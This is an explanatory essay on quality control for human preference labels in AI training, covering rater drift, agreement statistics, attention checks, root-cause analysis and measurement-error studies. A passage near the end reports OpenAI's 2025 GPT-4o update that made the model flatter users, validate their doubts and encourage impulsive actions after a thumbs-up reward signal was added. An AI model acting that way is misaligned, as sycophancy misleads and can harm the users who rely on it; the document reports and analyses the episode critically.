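Control charts are less well documented. *The Use of Quality Control and Data Mining Techniques* (von Davier, 2012) reviews ETS's research into tools from manufacturing and other fields, including Shewhart and CUSUM charts. Standard checks worked for tests given a few times a year but were not always adequate for tests given almost continuously. Von Davier called this kind of analysis "relatively new" and asked for more work on matching the methods to educational data.

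That research concerned scaled scores, which are final scores statistically adjusted for the difficulty of each test. A chart of scaled scores can move because the raters, the questions or the candidates have changed. Researchers who tried such charts on altered data from 71 administrations of a large language test first had to adjust for regular seasonal variation. A chart of preference labels would need a similar adjustment if, say, a vendor's student annotators left every summer.

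In *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, Wang and von Davier (2014) proposed and investigated several ways to monitor essay scores from people and from e-rater, ETS's automated scoring system, aiming for a standard approach across tests. Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018) explained how to use charts to monitor speech scores in *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses*. They still saw a need for testing organisations to establish rigorous monitoring procedures during live tests.

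ETS's publications document calibration and rater monitoring as working practice. Its researchers have also studied and recommended control charts, but the publications don't establish that ETS uses them to make decisions during routine scoring.

### Identical raters, three different verdicts

When an exam board reuses a question, it needs to know whether this year's raters are as strict as the previous ones. It usually checks by having the new raters rescore a sample of old answers. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) describes the common analysis, which measures how often the old and new scores match exactly or compares their averages with a t-test.

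Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show how badly the t-test can go wrong. In their example, answers can score 1 or 2, and new raters give each score half the time, whatever the old score was. The board rescores 100 old answers. Only the choice of answers differs between the rows:

| Old scores in the sample | New scores | Change in average | t-statistic | Apparent verdict |
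|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 50 ones, 50 twos | 0 | 0 | No drift |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 50 ones, 50 twos | −0.4 | −6.83 | More severe |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 50 ones, 50 twos | +0.3 | +4.66 | More lenient |

The published version of this table seems to have its labels for old and new scores swapped. As printed, the old scores would be evenly split in every case and the raters' behaviour would differ, which contradicts the table's title. The signs above use the corrected labels.

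Raters who score at random are an extreme case, but careful raters produce the same effect. Suppose 90 per cent of answers deserve a 2, the rest deserve a 1, and both old and new raters give the wrong score 10 per cent of the time. Half of the old 1s are then mistakes, because good answers wrongly scored 1 and poor answers correctly scored 1 each make up 9 per cent of all answers. If the board rescores 50 old 1s and 50 old 2s, about 25 scores go up and only five or six go down. The average rises by about 0.2, with a t-statistic of 3.8, and the new raters look lenient although they are as accurate as the old ones.

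A sample that matches the original distribution, with 18 old 1s and 82 old 2s, avoids the problem because about nine scores go up and nine go down. But a board often has good reason to rescore extra answers with rare scores, since it can't see how raters misuse a score that hardly appears. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American testing programme, mixes the two kinds of sample partly for this reason.

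### Comparing new raters with old second opinions

Donoghue and Sgammato's correction relies on answers that two raters scored in the original period. It considers only answers that the original first rater scored 1. Some of these have a second score from the original period, and others have a score from a new rater. If scoring hasn't changed, the two sets of scores should have the same average. In the example with careful raters, half of the scores in each set are 2s, so the apparent leniency disappears.

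The analyst repeats this for every old score *k* and combines the results. The version that worked best is

$$E_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k(\bar{x}_k-\bar{y}_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2}}$$

where *x̄<sub>k</sub>* and *ȳ<sub>k</sub>* are the two averages, *s<sub>k</sub>* is the standard error of their difference, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is how common the score was originally. If there is no drift, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution. How many old 1s or 2s the board chose to rescore no longer biases the answer, though it still affects the precision.

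Donoghue and Sgammato tested the method on simulated scores in 78,750 conditions, with 1,000 repetitions of each. They varied the number of rescored answers from 50 to 1,000, the number of possible scores, how answers were chosen, and the size of the drift. The ordinary t-test gave far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of each score, and usually too many with the mixed design. The corrected tests had average false alarm rates of about 2 per cent or less under every design, which is somewhat conservative.

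The weighted test detected 79 per cent of the simulated changes on average. That figure depends on the size of the changes, many of which were large, at half or one full standard deviation of answer quality. With samples of only 50 answers, detection improved slowly as the changes got larger. The test rarely detected when raters became more or less consistent without becoming stricter or more lenient. The report's new alternatives, which use only the order of the scores, performed almost as well.

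Developers of preference data could easily make the same mistake. Suppose half of the candidate pairs split the public 90 to 10 and half split it 60 to 40, and a developer keeps as anchors only the pairs on which three annotators all agreed. New annotators from the same public will match the unanimous label only about 80 per cent of the time. A developer who expected nearly 100 per cent would conclude that the new annotators were careless or had different tastes.

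A fair baseline is a fourth label from the original period that was not used to choose the pairs. It would also match about 80 per cent of the time. Developers who collect several labels per pair already have the data for this comparison if they keep the individual labels, not just the final one.

### How HelpSteer3-Preference reached a kappa of 0.89

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, including experienced programmers and people with science degrees. Three to five annotators rated each comparison from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They also had to justify their rating in a sentence or two, and they could use internet search but not a language model. Two vendors supplied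 the annotators, and the two groups used the rating scale rather differently.

The team then filtered the labels:

1. If any annotator said that neither response was valid, the team dropped the comparison.
2. Otherwise it kept the three labels closest to one another.
3. If those three still differed by more than two points, it dropped the comparison.
4. It averaged the three labels and rounded the result to the nearest whole number.

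Suppose five annotators answer 2, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The team keeps 2, 2 and 3, and the final label is 2. Two of the five preferred the other response, one of them strongly, but the comparison now looks nearly unanimous.

The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 on the filtered data. This version of Cohen's kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their size. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared difference between two annotators' labels on the same item to the average squared difference expected by chance. The paper interprets the result as evidence of strong reliability and credits strict recruitment, the removal of weak annotators, and the filtering.

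The filtering alone could produce a figure this high. If five annotators ignored the responses and chose at random among the six strengths, every comparison would survive the filter, because at least three of the five labels always fall on the same side, and labels on the same side never differ by more than two points. The three closest labels would have an average squared difference of about 1.03, against 9.3 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.89 (or 0.82 if the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point instead of two). With three random annotators per comparison, the filter would drop 72 per cent of the data, and the rest would have a kappa of 0.83.

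HelpSteer3's annotators clearly did not choose at random. Reward models trained on their labels scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench and 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model picks the better response. According to the paper, these scores are about ten points above those of the best earlier reward models. Random labels could not have produced them. The evidence of the annotators' care comes from these results, because the kappa would have been high even if they had chosen at random.

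To measure the original process, the team would have to calculate kappa before filtering, for example from two randomly chosen labels on every comparison, including those it later dropped. The share of dropped comparisons would also be informative. A control chart should plot the unfiltered figures, because a vendor whose annotators became careless could keep delivering data with a kappa near 0.89 while the share of dropped comparisons rose or the kept labels became less meaningful.

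The filter may still be a reasonable way to prepare training data, since it removes some real mistakes, but it can't distinguish mistakes from minority opinions. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a pair of responses, the majority of five careful annotators will prefer the less popular one 32 per cent of the time. The filter would then usually discard the labels that reflect the more popular view.

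### Attention tests and written reasons

The Community Alignment team had its annotators complete ten training tasks before the main collection. Some tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the request. A user might ask for an essay for a school science project and get an essay, a recipe, a joke and text about booking a Mediterranean cruise.

Tests made up 9.4 per cent of training tasks, or slightly less than one per annotator on average. Annotators were removed after failing two. If the software placed the tests at random, only about a quarter of annotators would have seen two or more. Someone who clicked at random would fail three tests in four but would have only about a 15 per cent chance of being removed during training.

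The group rule distinguished good queues from bad ones much more reliably. Each queue held 500 annotators from one country and language, so the 85 per cent pass mark applied to about 470 tests. A queue with a true pass rate of 80 per cent would have well under a 1 per cent chance of passing, and a queue at 90 per cent would almost always pass. But the average can hide careless work. If careful annotators never fail, a queue could still reach 85 per cent with up to 20 per cent of its annotators clicking at random.

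Written justifications fill some of this gap. Annotators had to explain each choice during training, and auditors graded the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as low, medium or high quality. At least 85 per cent had to be medium or high before a queue could move on. In the main collection, the team asked for reasons for 28 per cent of annotations. It removed annotators who repeatedly wrote poor ones, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them.

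An attention test shows whether an annotator read the responses, and a written explanation gives some idea of whether she compared them. Unlike gold items, explanations can also be used to check work on pairs with no agreed answer. But they partly test writing ability. The team required explanations in English, even from annotators working in Hindi or Portuguese, so that managers could audit every region. A careful annotator with weak English could therefore look worse than a careless one who writes fluently.

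The team acted on its checks, removing more than 350 people from a project that ended with 3,603 annotators. That count isn't enough to tell how many of those people were careless, or how many careless annotators stayed. Rules that count failures are also most likely to penalize those who do the most work. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so the busiest had far more opportunities to fail twice.

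### The risks of other fixed cut-offs

Other datasets rely on similar rules, and each is a small sampling plan with unstated risks. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) gives an example with batches of 40 questions about offensive tweets. Five were checks: one attention check, two repeated questions and two tweets with obvious answers. The researchers removed every batch with two or more wrong answers on the checks. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), annotators saw three attention checks per 30 posts, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) used five checks and apparently flagged anyone who failed even one.

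If checks are independent, the binomial distribution gives the risks for a mostly attentive annotator, who fails 5 per cent of checks, and an inattentive one, who fails half:

| Rule | Attentive annotator caught | Inattentive annotator caught |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more failures in five | 2% | 81% |
| Two or more failures in three | 0.7% | 50% |
| Any failure in five | 23% | 97% |

The rule with three checks misses half of the inattentive annotators. The strictest rule catches nearly all of them but also wrongly flags many attentive ones, which is tolerable only if a flag leads to further review. In *Whose View of Safety?*, the researchers reviewed the flagged annotators' comments and the time they spent on each item before marking 20 people as low quality overall.

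The tweet project's rule removed 12 per cent of the data, but that figure does not show how many batches came from careless annotators. The rule would have removed about the same share if every annotator had failed one check in eight, and the discarded work would then have been no worse than the rest.

*Whose View of Safety?* also flagged people who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, in case they were clicking one answer throughout. The dataset was meant to capture different views of which images are harmful, so this flag could pick out a tolerant annotator as easily as a lazy one. The documentation gives the time limit as 20 minutes, "assuming '20' refers to a unit of time", and this uncertainty makes the rule hard for others to repeat.

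### HPSv3's entrance test as a sampling plan

The entrance test for *HPSv3* allowed candidates to differ from a panel of artists on four of 20 image pairs. Suppose the team wanted to admit people who match the panel 90 per cent of the time and turn away those who match it 70 per cent of the time. With the usual risks of 5 and 10 per cent, the smallest suitable test has 33 pairs and requires 27 right answers:

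| Long-run match with the panel | Passes with 16 of 20 | Passes with 27 of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 70% | 24% | 9% |
| 80% | 63% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 96% |

The actual test passes most good candidates but also admits nearly a quarter of the weak ones. If equal numbers of candidates matched the panel 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, 13 per cent of those admitted would come from the weakest group. Retakes would make this worse, because a candidate at 70 per cent would have a 56 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Adding thirteen image pairs per candidate would have improved the test with little extra work for a project that collected more than a million comparisons.

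The panel's 20 artists did not all agree either, reaching a "convergence rate" of 80 per cent. If that means the average artist agreed with the panel's choice on 80 per cent of pairs, a typical panel member would have had a 37 per cent chance of failing the test. The test therefore measures how closely a candidate's taste matches that of the majority of artists, which is related to, but different from, how carefully the candidate works.

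Weak annotators mattered less once the main work began, because 9 to 19 people judged each pair. For most of the data, the team trained its model only on pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence level" above 95 per cent. If that level is the share of annotators who agreed, the rule required unanimity, because even 18 out of 19 is 94.7 per cent. Nine annotators would be unanimous on 39 per cent of the pairs that split the public 90 to 10. Collecting this many labels per pair makes individual mistakes nearly harmless, but the selection rule leaves the model few close calls to learn from.

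### What dataset papers report

These are well-documented projects, and most datasets come with less information. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about half of which reported human annotation or checking. They judged the quality management of 30 per cent to be subpar. Among papers with human annotation, the share that reported each method was:

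| Method | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Inter-annotator agreement | 52% |
| A separate validation step | 41% |
| Repeated rounds of annotation and correction | 22% |
| An estimated error rate | 18% |
| A qualification test | 18% |
| Training for annotators | 18% |
| Removal of poor annotators | 13% |
| Gold items | 9% |

One person classified all the papers in the survey, though he checked them repeatedly, and some teams may have trained their annotators without reporting it. The papers came from leading language research conferences and a list of popular datasets as of November 2022, so few of them concerned preference labels. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych expect actual practice to be worse than their figures indicate.

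The median reported error rate was 6 per cent. Half of the rates estimated from a sample were based on 200 items or fewer, and none of the papers gave a statistical reason for the sample size. The survey recommends inspecting at least 500 items.

Some bad estimates would not improve with a larger sample. The survey gives the example of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7 per cent, but later researchers checked every item and found 23.9 per cent. At that rate, a random sample of 300 should contain about 72 errors, give or take about seven, and the creators found about 20. That gap is too large to be chance. Either the sample was not random or, more likely, the original inspectors missed most of the errors or applied a looser standard.

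The survey lists stability, meaning that the output does not drift over time, as one quality of a good dataset, but none of the 23 methods it counts is a control chart. The closest is its recommended cycle, in which annotators finish a batch, someone evaluates it, and the team corrects the process before the next batch. The survey suggests that the team can inspect a smaller fraction once the work is stable. Dodge's continuous sampling plan applies the same idea with an exact rule.

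Newer datasets show a similar pattern. *CommunityBench* (2026) had three people judge every comparison independently, and *ConVAWG* (2026) could exclude annotators who failed more than two attention checks. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* also banned the use of AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged attempts to copy text, because annotators can now hand their work to a chatbot. None of the published quality procedures for these datasets, or for HelpSteer3-Preference, Community Alignment, HPSv3 and *Whose View of Safety?*, includes a control chart or an acceptance sampling plan.

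Some annotation projects may use control charts without reporting it. Vendors recruit and manage many of the annotators, as Scale AI did for three of HelpSteer3's four subsets, and a customer's paper doesn't have to describe how the vendor monitors its staff. The largest developers publish even less about their preference data. If a vendor keeps control charts, the evidence is probably in its internal records.

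## Tracing bad feedback to its causes

When a control chart signals or a sampling plan rejects a batch, the developer still has to find out why. In root-cause analysis, the investigator defines the fault, splits the data by possible source, ranks the sources, proposes causes, changes one thing, and checks whether the fault lessens.

### From a count of faults to an experiment

Suppose an inspector checks 2,000 randomly chosen preference labels from March and finds 160 that break the guidelines. That is 8 per cent, twice February's rate. "Quality fell" is too vague to investigate, so she sorts the 160 labels by what the annotator did:

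| Fault | Labels | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred a response with an invented citation | 72 | 45% |
| Ignored a length limit in the prompt | 40 | 70% |
| Preferred a response in the wrong language | 24 | 85% |
| Preferred dangerous advice | 16 | 95% |
| Other | 8 | 100% |

A Pareto chart shows these counts as bars, tallest first, with a line for the running total. Real annotation problems can be just as lopsided. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), which studied how annotators classify persuasive language in commercial documents, found that unstable judgments were concentrated in a few criteria. The chart ranks faults only by frequency, so a developer who cares most about safety might still start with the 16 labels that favoured dangerous advice.

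The inspector starts with the invented citations and compares vendors and devices:

| | Labels inspected | Invented citations preferred | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 1,600 | 58 | 3.6% |
| Vendor B | 400 | 14 | 3.5% |
| Computers | 1,500 | 18 | 1.2% |
| Tablets | 500 | 54 | 10.8% |

Vendor A produced four-fifths of both the faults and the labels, so its fault rate is the same as the overall rate. The fault rate on tablets is nine times the rate on computers, but this is only a lead, because if you split the data in 20 irrelevant ways, about one should look significant at the 5 per cent level.

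Investigators often collect possible causes in a cause-and-effect diagram, also called a fishbone. The fault is the head of the fish, and each bone is a possible cause. For labels, the main bones might be people, instructions, software, response pairs and working conditions. Working conditions could include strain that affects a whole shift, an idea similar to a hypothesis in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). *Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, a review from veterinary medicine, points out that the order of the bones implies no priority.

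The "five whys" technique, which comes from Toyota, then follows one possible cause backwards:

1. Why did annotators on tablets prefer invented citations? They didn't look the citations up.
2. Why not? Looking one up means leaving the task page.
3. Why does that put them off? When they return, the page reloads and their written explanation is gone.
4. Why is it gone? A software update in early March turned off automatic saving on tablets.
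5. Why did nobody notice? The vendor tests updates only on computers.

Each answer needs its own evidence. Checking the third answer requires talking to annotators, but the vendor's release notes can confirm the fourth. *Applying the Toyota production system*, a study of how a hospital moves patients to surgery, recommends also working forwards from the supposed cause to see whether it leads to the problem.

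The vendor then turns automatic saving back on for a randomly chosen half of the annotators who use tablets. Suppose the next 500 inspected labels from each half include 20 faults with saving and 54 without it. The fault rates are 4 and 10.8 per cent, a difference of about four standard errors if the labels are independent. The missing feature was therefore a cause, but probably not the only one, since the rate on computers is 1.2 per cent.

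The comparison group matters because faults often subside on their own. On the gold-item chart that signals at twelve errors in 50, the point after a false signal has a 99.7 per cent chance of falling below twelve, so a retraining session held that week would look successful even if it had no effect.

### Stopping at a convenient cause

The inspector could have stopped after the first "why", concluded that annotators on tablets were careless, and retrained them. The main objection to root-cause exercises is that they often stop this early, at a cause that is easy to blame or fix.

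The usual instructions for asking why can encourage people to stop too early. In *Utilizing process mining in quality management*, a case study from radiation oncology, the team stops when the answers reach the boundary of its system, such as the state of the national economy. That is sensible if nobody can change anything beyond that boundary. But a vendor's managers might treat pay per task as fixed, even though it costs annotators money whenever they check a citation and the developer could change it in the next contract.

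Card (2016) notes in *The problem with '5 whys'* that health organisations widely promote the 5 whys technique without evidence that it works, and objects that it follows a single path to a single cause. In practice, each "why" can have several answers. In *Protocol for Designing New Functional Food*, a team developing a snack for athletes found more branches at each "why" and had to draw a fishbone diagram as well.

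The main criticism of root-cause analysis in *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of inquiries in mental health services, is also that it oversimplifies causes. One study it cites found that such inquiries rarely identify a root cause and are poorly suited to rare, complex events such as suicide. Root-cause analysis should work better for labelling, because the same faults recur often and a developer can test a change on randomly chosen annotators within days.

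### Two vendors, two ways of using the scale

On the −3 to 3 scale used in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, labels from the vendor Scale AI peak near −2 and 2, while those from Translated, which handled languages other than English, peak near zero. Wang and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give strong judgments. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, and so left smaller differences between the responses.

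The available data count against the simple version of either explanation. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe an earlier dataset that makes a useful comparison:

| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Peak | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and 2 | 2.04 |
| STEM | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and 2 | 2.06 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | −2 and 2 | 1.92 |
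| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 0 | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 0 | 1.72 |

Neither the vendor nor the source of the prompts explains the pattern alone, because HelpSteer2-Preference would then have two peaks in the first case and Code would have one in the second. Either could still contribute. Scale AI may have changed its training between projects, or coding questions may more often produce one answer that plainly fails. The workforce also changed. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes about 1,000 annotators, all based in the United States, while three-quarters of those who later worked on Code lived elsewhere.

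The written guidelines make a vendor effect possible. Annotators also rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the guidelines tied the strength of a preference to the difference between the ratings. A one-point difference could count as either "slightly better" or "better", so two vendors could train people differently while both following the guidelines. A simple first check would be to compare the strengths that each vendor's annotators chose for pairs with the same difference in helpfulness.

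The team's filter exaggerates any such difference. When three annotators split two to one, the filter keeps a comparison with labels of −1, −1 and 1 as a tie but drops one with labels of −2, −2 and 2. An analyst should therefore compare the vendors' individual labels from before filtering.

Translated labelled nothing from WildChat, so the existing data cannot fully separate vendor from prompts. A crossed comparison would fill the gap. The developer would take French and Korean prompts from both collections, generate responses with the same models, and have fluent annotators at both vendors label every pair under the same guidelines. The table gives invented results for the average strength of a label, ignoring its direction:

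| Explanation | Scale AI, ShareGPT | Scale AI, WildChat | Translated, ShareGPT | Translated, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor only | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Prompts only | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Both equally | 1.85 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.85 |

The comparison needs many annotators as well as many pairs. If annotators' personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between vendors has a standard error of 0.19 with five people per vendor, however many pairs each person labels. With fifty people per vendor, it falls to 0.06.

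Even a clear vendor effect wouldn't show that training caused it, because vendors also differ in recruitment, pay and software. A vendor could test the effect of training by randomly assigning new annotators to two courses that differ only in whether the worked examples use strong or cautious ratings. Wang and colleagues report no such experiment and present both their explanations as hypotheses.

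### Why annotators disagree

Disagreement between annotators doesn't by itself show that there is a fault. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). They selected pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2.

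They developed ten categories of causes from 100 of these pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each to see whether they agreed, and reached a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The most common causes outside refusals were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
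| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual taste rather than mistakes. Annotators may disagree about a single pair for several reasons. Four of the categories of reasons concern refusals, which were a frequent source of disagreement in MultiPref but not in HelpSteer2.

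That conclusion is plausible, but this evidence for it is limited. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or judge differently. No category covers an annotator who clicked without reading. If such an annotator disagreed with the others about two responses of different lengths, the researchers could easily have attributed the disagreement to length.

They also classified only pairs that divided the annotators. If responses differ in length just as often when annotators agree, length may not explain the disagreement. A developer could test this by shortening the longer response without removing important content, showing the edited pair to a random half of the annotators, and checking whether they disagree less.

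*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) groups the causes of annotator disagreement by remedy. Annotators who misunderstand a task need better training or quality control. Vague instructions need rewriting. Differences in values require a decision about whose views the data should represent, and retraining annotators would only hide those differences.

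To help tell these apart, Oesterling and colleagues infer each annotator's unwritten rules from her labels. Software marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in a text, and a simple model learns which concepts lead that annotator to call it unsafe. In tests on AI annotators, the models predicted more than 80 per cent of labels. They also predicted how labels would change when the researchers edited the texts, which is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the supposed cause.

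Ghafouri and colleagues suggest remedies specific to preference data. For greetings and routine facts, where annotators may have no real preference, a developer could ask only whether each response is acceptable. The developer could also replace a word that people interpret differently, such as "helpful", with a rubric and examples.

### Predicting errors in Apple's search ratings

Splitting data by hand works for a few variables at a time. In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023, journal publication 2024), Apple researchers used machine learning to combine dozens of variables. The data came from a large programme in which people rate search results for music, video and apps on a five-step scale from "perfect" to "unacceptable". Experts had audited all 42,611 ratings, which came from 751 annotators.

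The researchers trained a model to predict which ratings were wrong. It used the annotator's recent error rate and experience, the time she spent on the task, how far she was into the work session, and details of the search. When given a wrong rating and a correct one, both picked at random, the model assigned the wrong one a higher risk 75 per cent of the time for music and 65 per cent for video and apps. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. For music, auditing the riskiest ratings first would find 80 per cent of the errors in about 3,000 audits instead of 5,000.

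A high predicted risk is still far from proof of an error. The paper reports a precision of 0.56 for music. If this is an average over flagged and unflagged ratings, only about one flagged rating in six was wrong, which fits the reported accuracy of 0.71 and overall error rate of about 10 per cent. Those two figures are incompatible with the usual meaning of precision, which would be that 56 per cent of flagged ratings were wrong.

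A good predictor of errors may not be a cause of them. For music, the strongest predictor was the annotator's error rate over the previous 28 days, which is an earlier measurement of the same problem. Time on task also helped predict errors, but this may be because hard searches both take longer and produce more errors.

Audits chosen by predicted risk overstate the overall error rate because they target suspicious labels. The first 100 music audits would find errors at more than four times the average rate, so a developer needs a separate random sample for a control chart. The results also come from ratings that experts could check against detailed rules. The researchers suggest extending the method to language-model training, where guidelines may be vaguer and harder to enforce.

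### Tracing a fault back from the trained model

Some problems become visible only after training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The release finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in unusual detail.

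OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. It added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and results on its other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so the company released it.

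What OpenAI did is known, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have caused the problem together. It believed they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

Restoring the old version couldn't show which change was responsible, because it removed all of them at once. Testing each change separately might also miss the cause if the changes did harm only in combination. To separate the effects of the three named changes, OpenAI would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and measure sycophancy in each. The post doesn't describe an experiment like this.

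The users who pressed thumbs-up on GPT‑4o's responses may have been sincere. But their approval was the wrong measure of whether the model was good for them, so a control chart of it would probably have shown an improvement. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff eventually split the mentions by the personality users had selected and found that "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of all other responses.

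The investigators then compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the responses with those words. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, which suggests that the habit had spread. The post doesn't say whether that reward was based on human labels, but a developer could trace a quirk in preference data in the same way.

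OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often, but retiring the personality that produced two-thirds of the mentions would have reduced them whatever had caused the habit. GPT-5.5, which had started training before the discovery, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even without the personality. OpenAI found many examples in GPT-5.5's training data, which fits its explanation that later models learned the habit from earlier models' responses. The evidence is strong but circumstantial. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often they mention goblins.

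## What repeated judgments show when there is no answer key

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins, but most faults in preference labels are harder to count because nobody has the right answers. Manufacturers face a milder version of this problem when they test a new gauge on parts whose exact size they don't know. They measure the same parts several times and see how much the readings vary.

### Testing the gauge before the parts

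JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2023) describes the usual study. An engineer takes a random sample of parts that covers the whole range of sizes, picks several operators at random, and has each of them measure each part several times. The variance of all the readings then splits into four terms:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{part}} + \sigma^2_{\text{operator}} + \sigma^2_{\text{operator}\times\text{part}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}$$

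The part term reflects real differences between the parts being measured, such as steel rods. The operator term is large if some people read every rod too high, and the operator-by-part term is large if some people read only the thin rods too high. The repeat term covers differences between one person's readings of one rod. JMP (2026) calls the repeat term repeatability and the sum of the two operator terms reproducibility. Repeatability and reproducibility together make up the measurement error. *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook, Chapter 2* (Croarkin, 2003) also covers stability, which is whether the instrument still behaves the same way later.

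None of this would reveal a gauge that reads every rod a millimetre too long. Finding that fault requires a rod of known length.

### Splitting the variance of a preference label

The same study works for preference labels if several annotators judge the same pairs more than once. Code a choice of the first response as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. If the software randomises the order, the labels average about zero and have a variance of about 1. The correlation between two labels is then twice their agreement rate minus one. Suppose a developer finds these rates:

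| Two labels from | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same annotator on the same pair | 80% | 0.60 |
| Different annotators on the same pair | 65% | 0.30 |
| The same annotator on different pairs | 50% | 0 |

Labels from different annotators have only the pair in common, so the pair accounts for 0.30 of the variance. One annotator's two labels on a pair also share her taste, which adds another 0.30. The remaining 0.40 is repeat error. The annotator term is zero because here it measures only a habit of favouring the first or second response. Even an annotator who chose the first response 60 per cent of the time would have a correlation of only 0.04 between her labels on different pairs.

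A factory would count 0.70 of this variance as measurement error. A common rule in the car industry is to reject a gauge if the standard deviation of its error exceeds 30 per cent of the total standard deviation, and here the figure would be 84 per cent. But 0.30 of the supposed error is stable differences in taste, which a developer may want to keep.

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, makes that choice explicit. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites the theory's 1972 founding book and an earlier application to manual annotation. The theory treats the people and tasks in a study as samples from larger populations, and the analyst must state which population the result should apply to. The analyst estimates the variance terms from a first study, then uses them to predict how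 reliable other designs would be. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does this for exam essays scored by two human and seven AI raters.

With *a* annotators who each judge a pair *r* times, the reliability of the average label as a measure of what annotators in general prefer is

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + \dfrac{0.30}{a} + \dfrac{0.40}{a\,r}}$$

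| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One annotator, once | 0.30 |
| One annotator, five times | 0.44 |
| Five annotators, once each | 0.68 |
| Ten annotators, once each | 0.81 |

Asking one person the same question five times and averaging her answers reduces her repeat error but does not remove the effect of her taste. If the developer wants to know her preferences, perhaps to personalise a model, her taste is part of what the labels should measure, and the same five labels have a reliability of 0.88.

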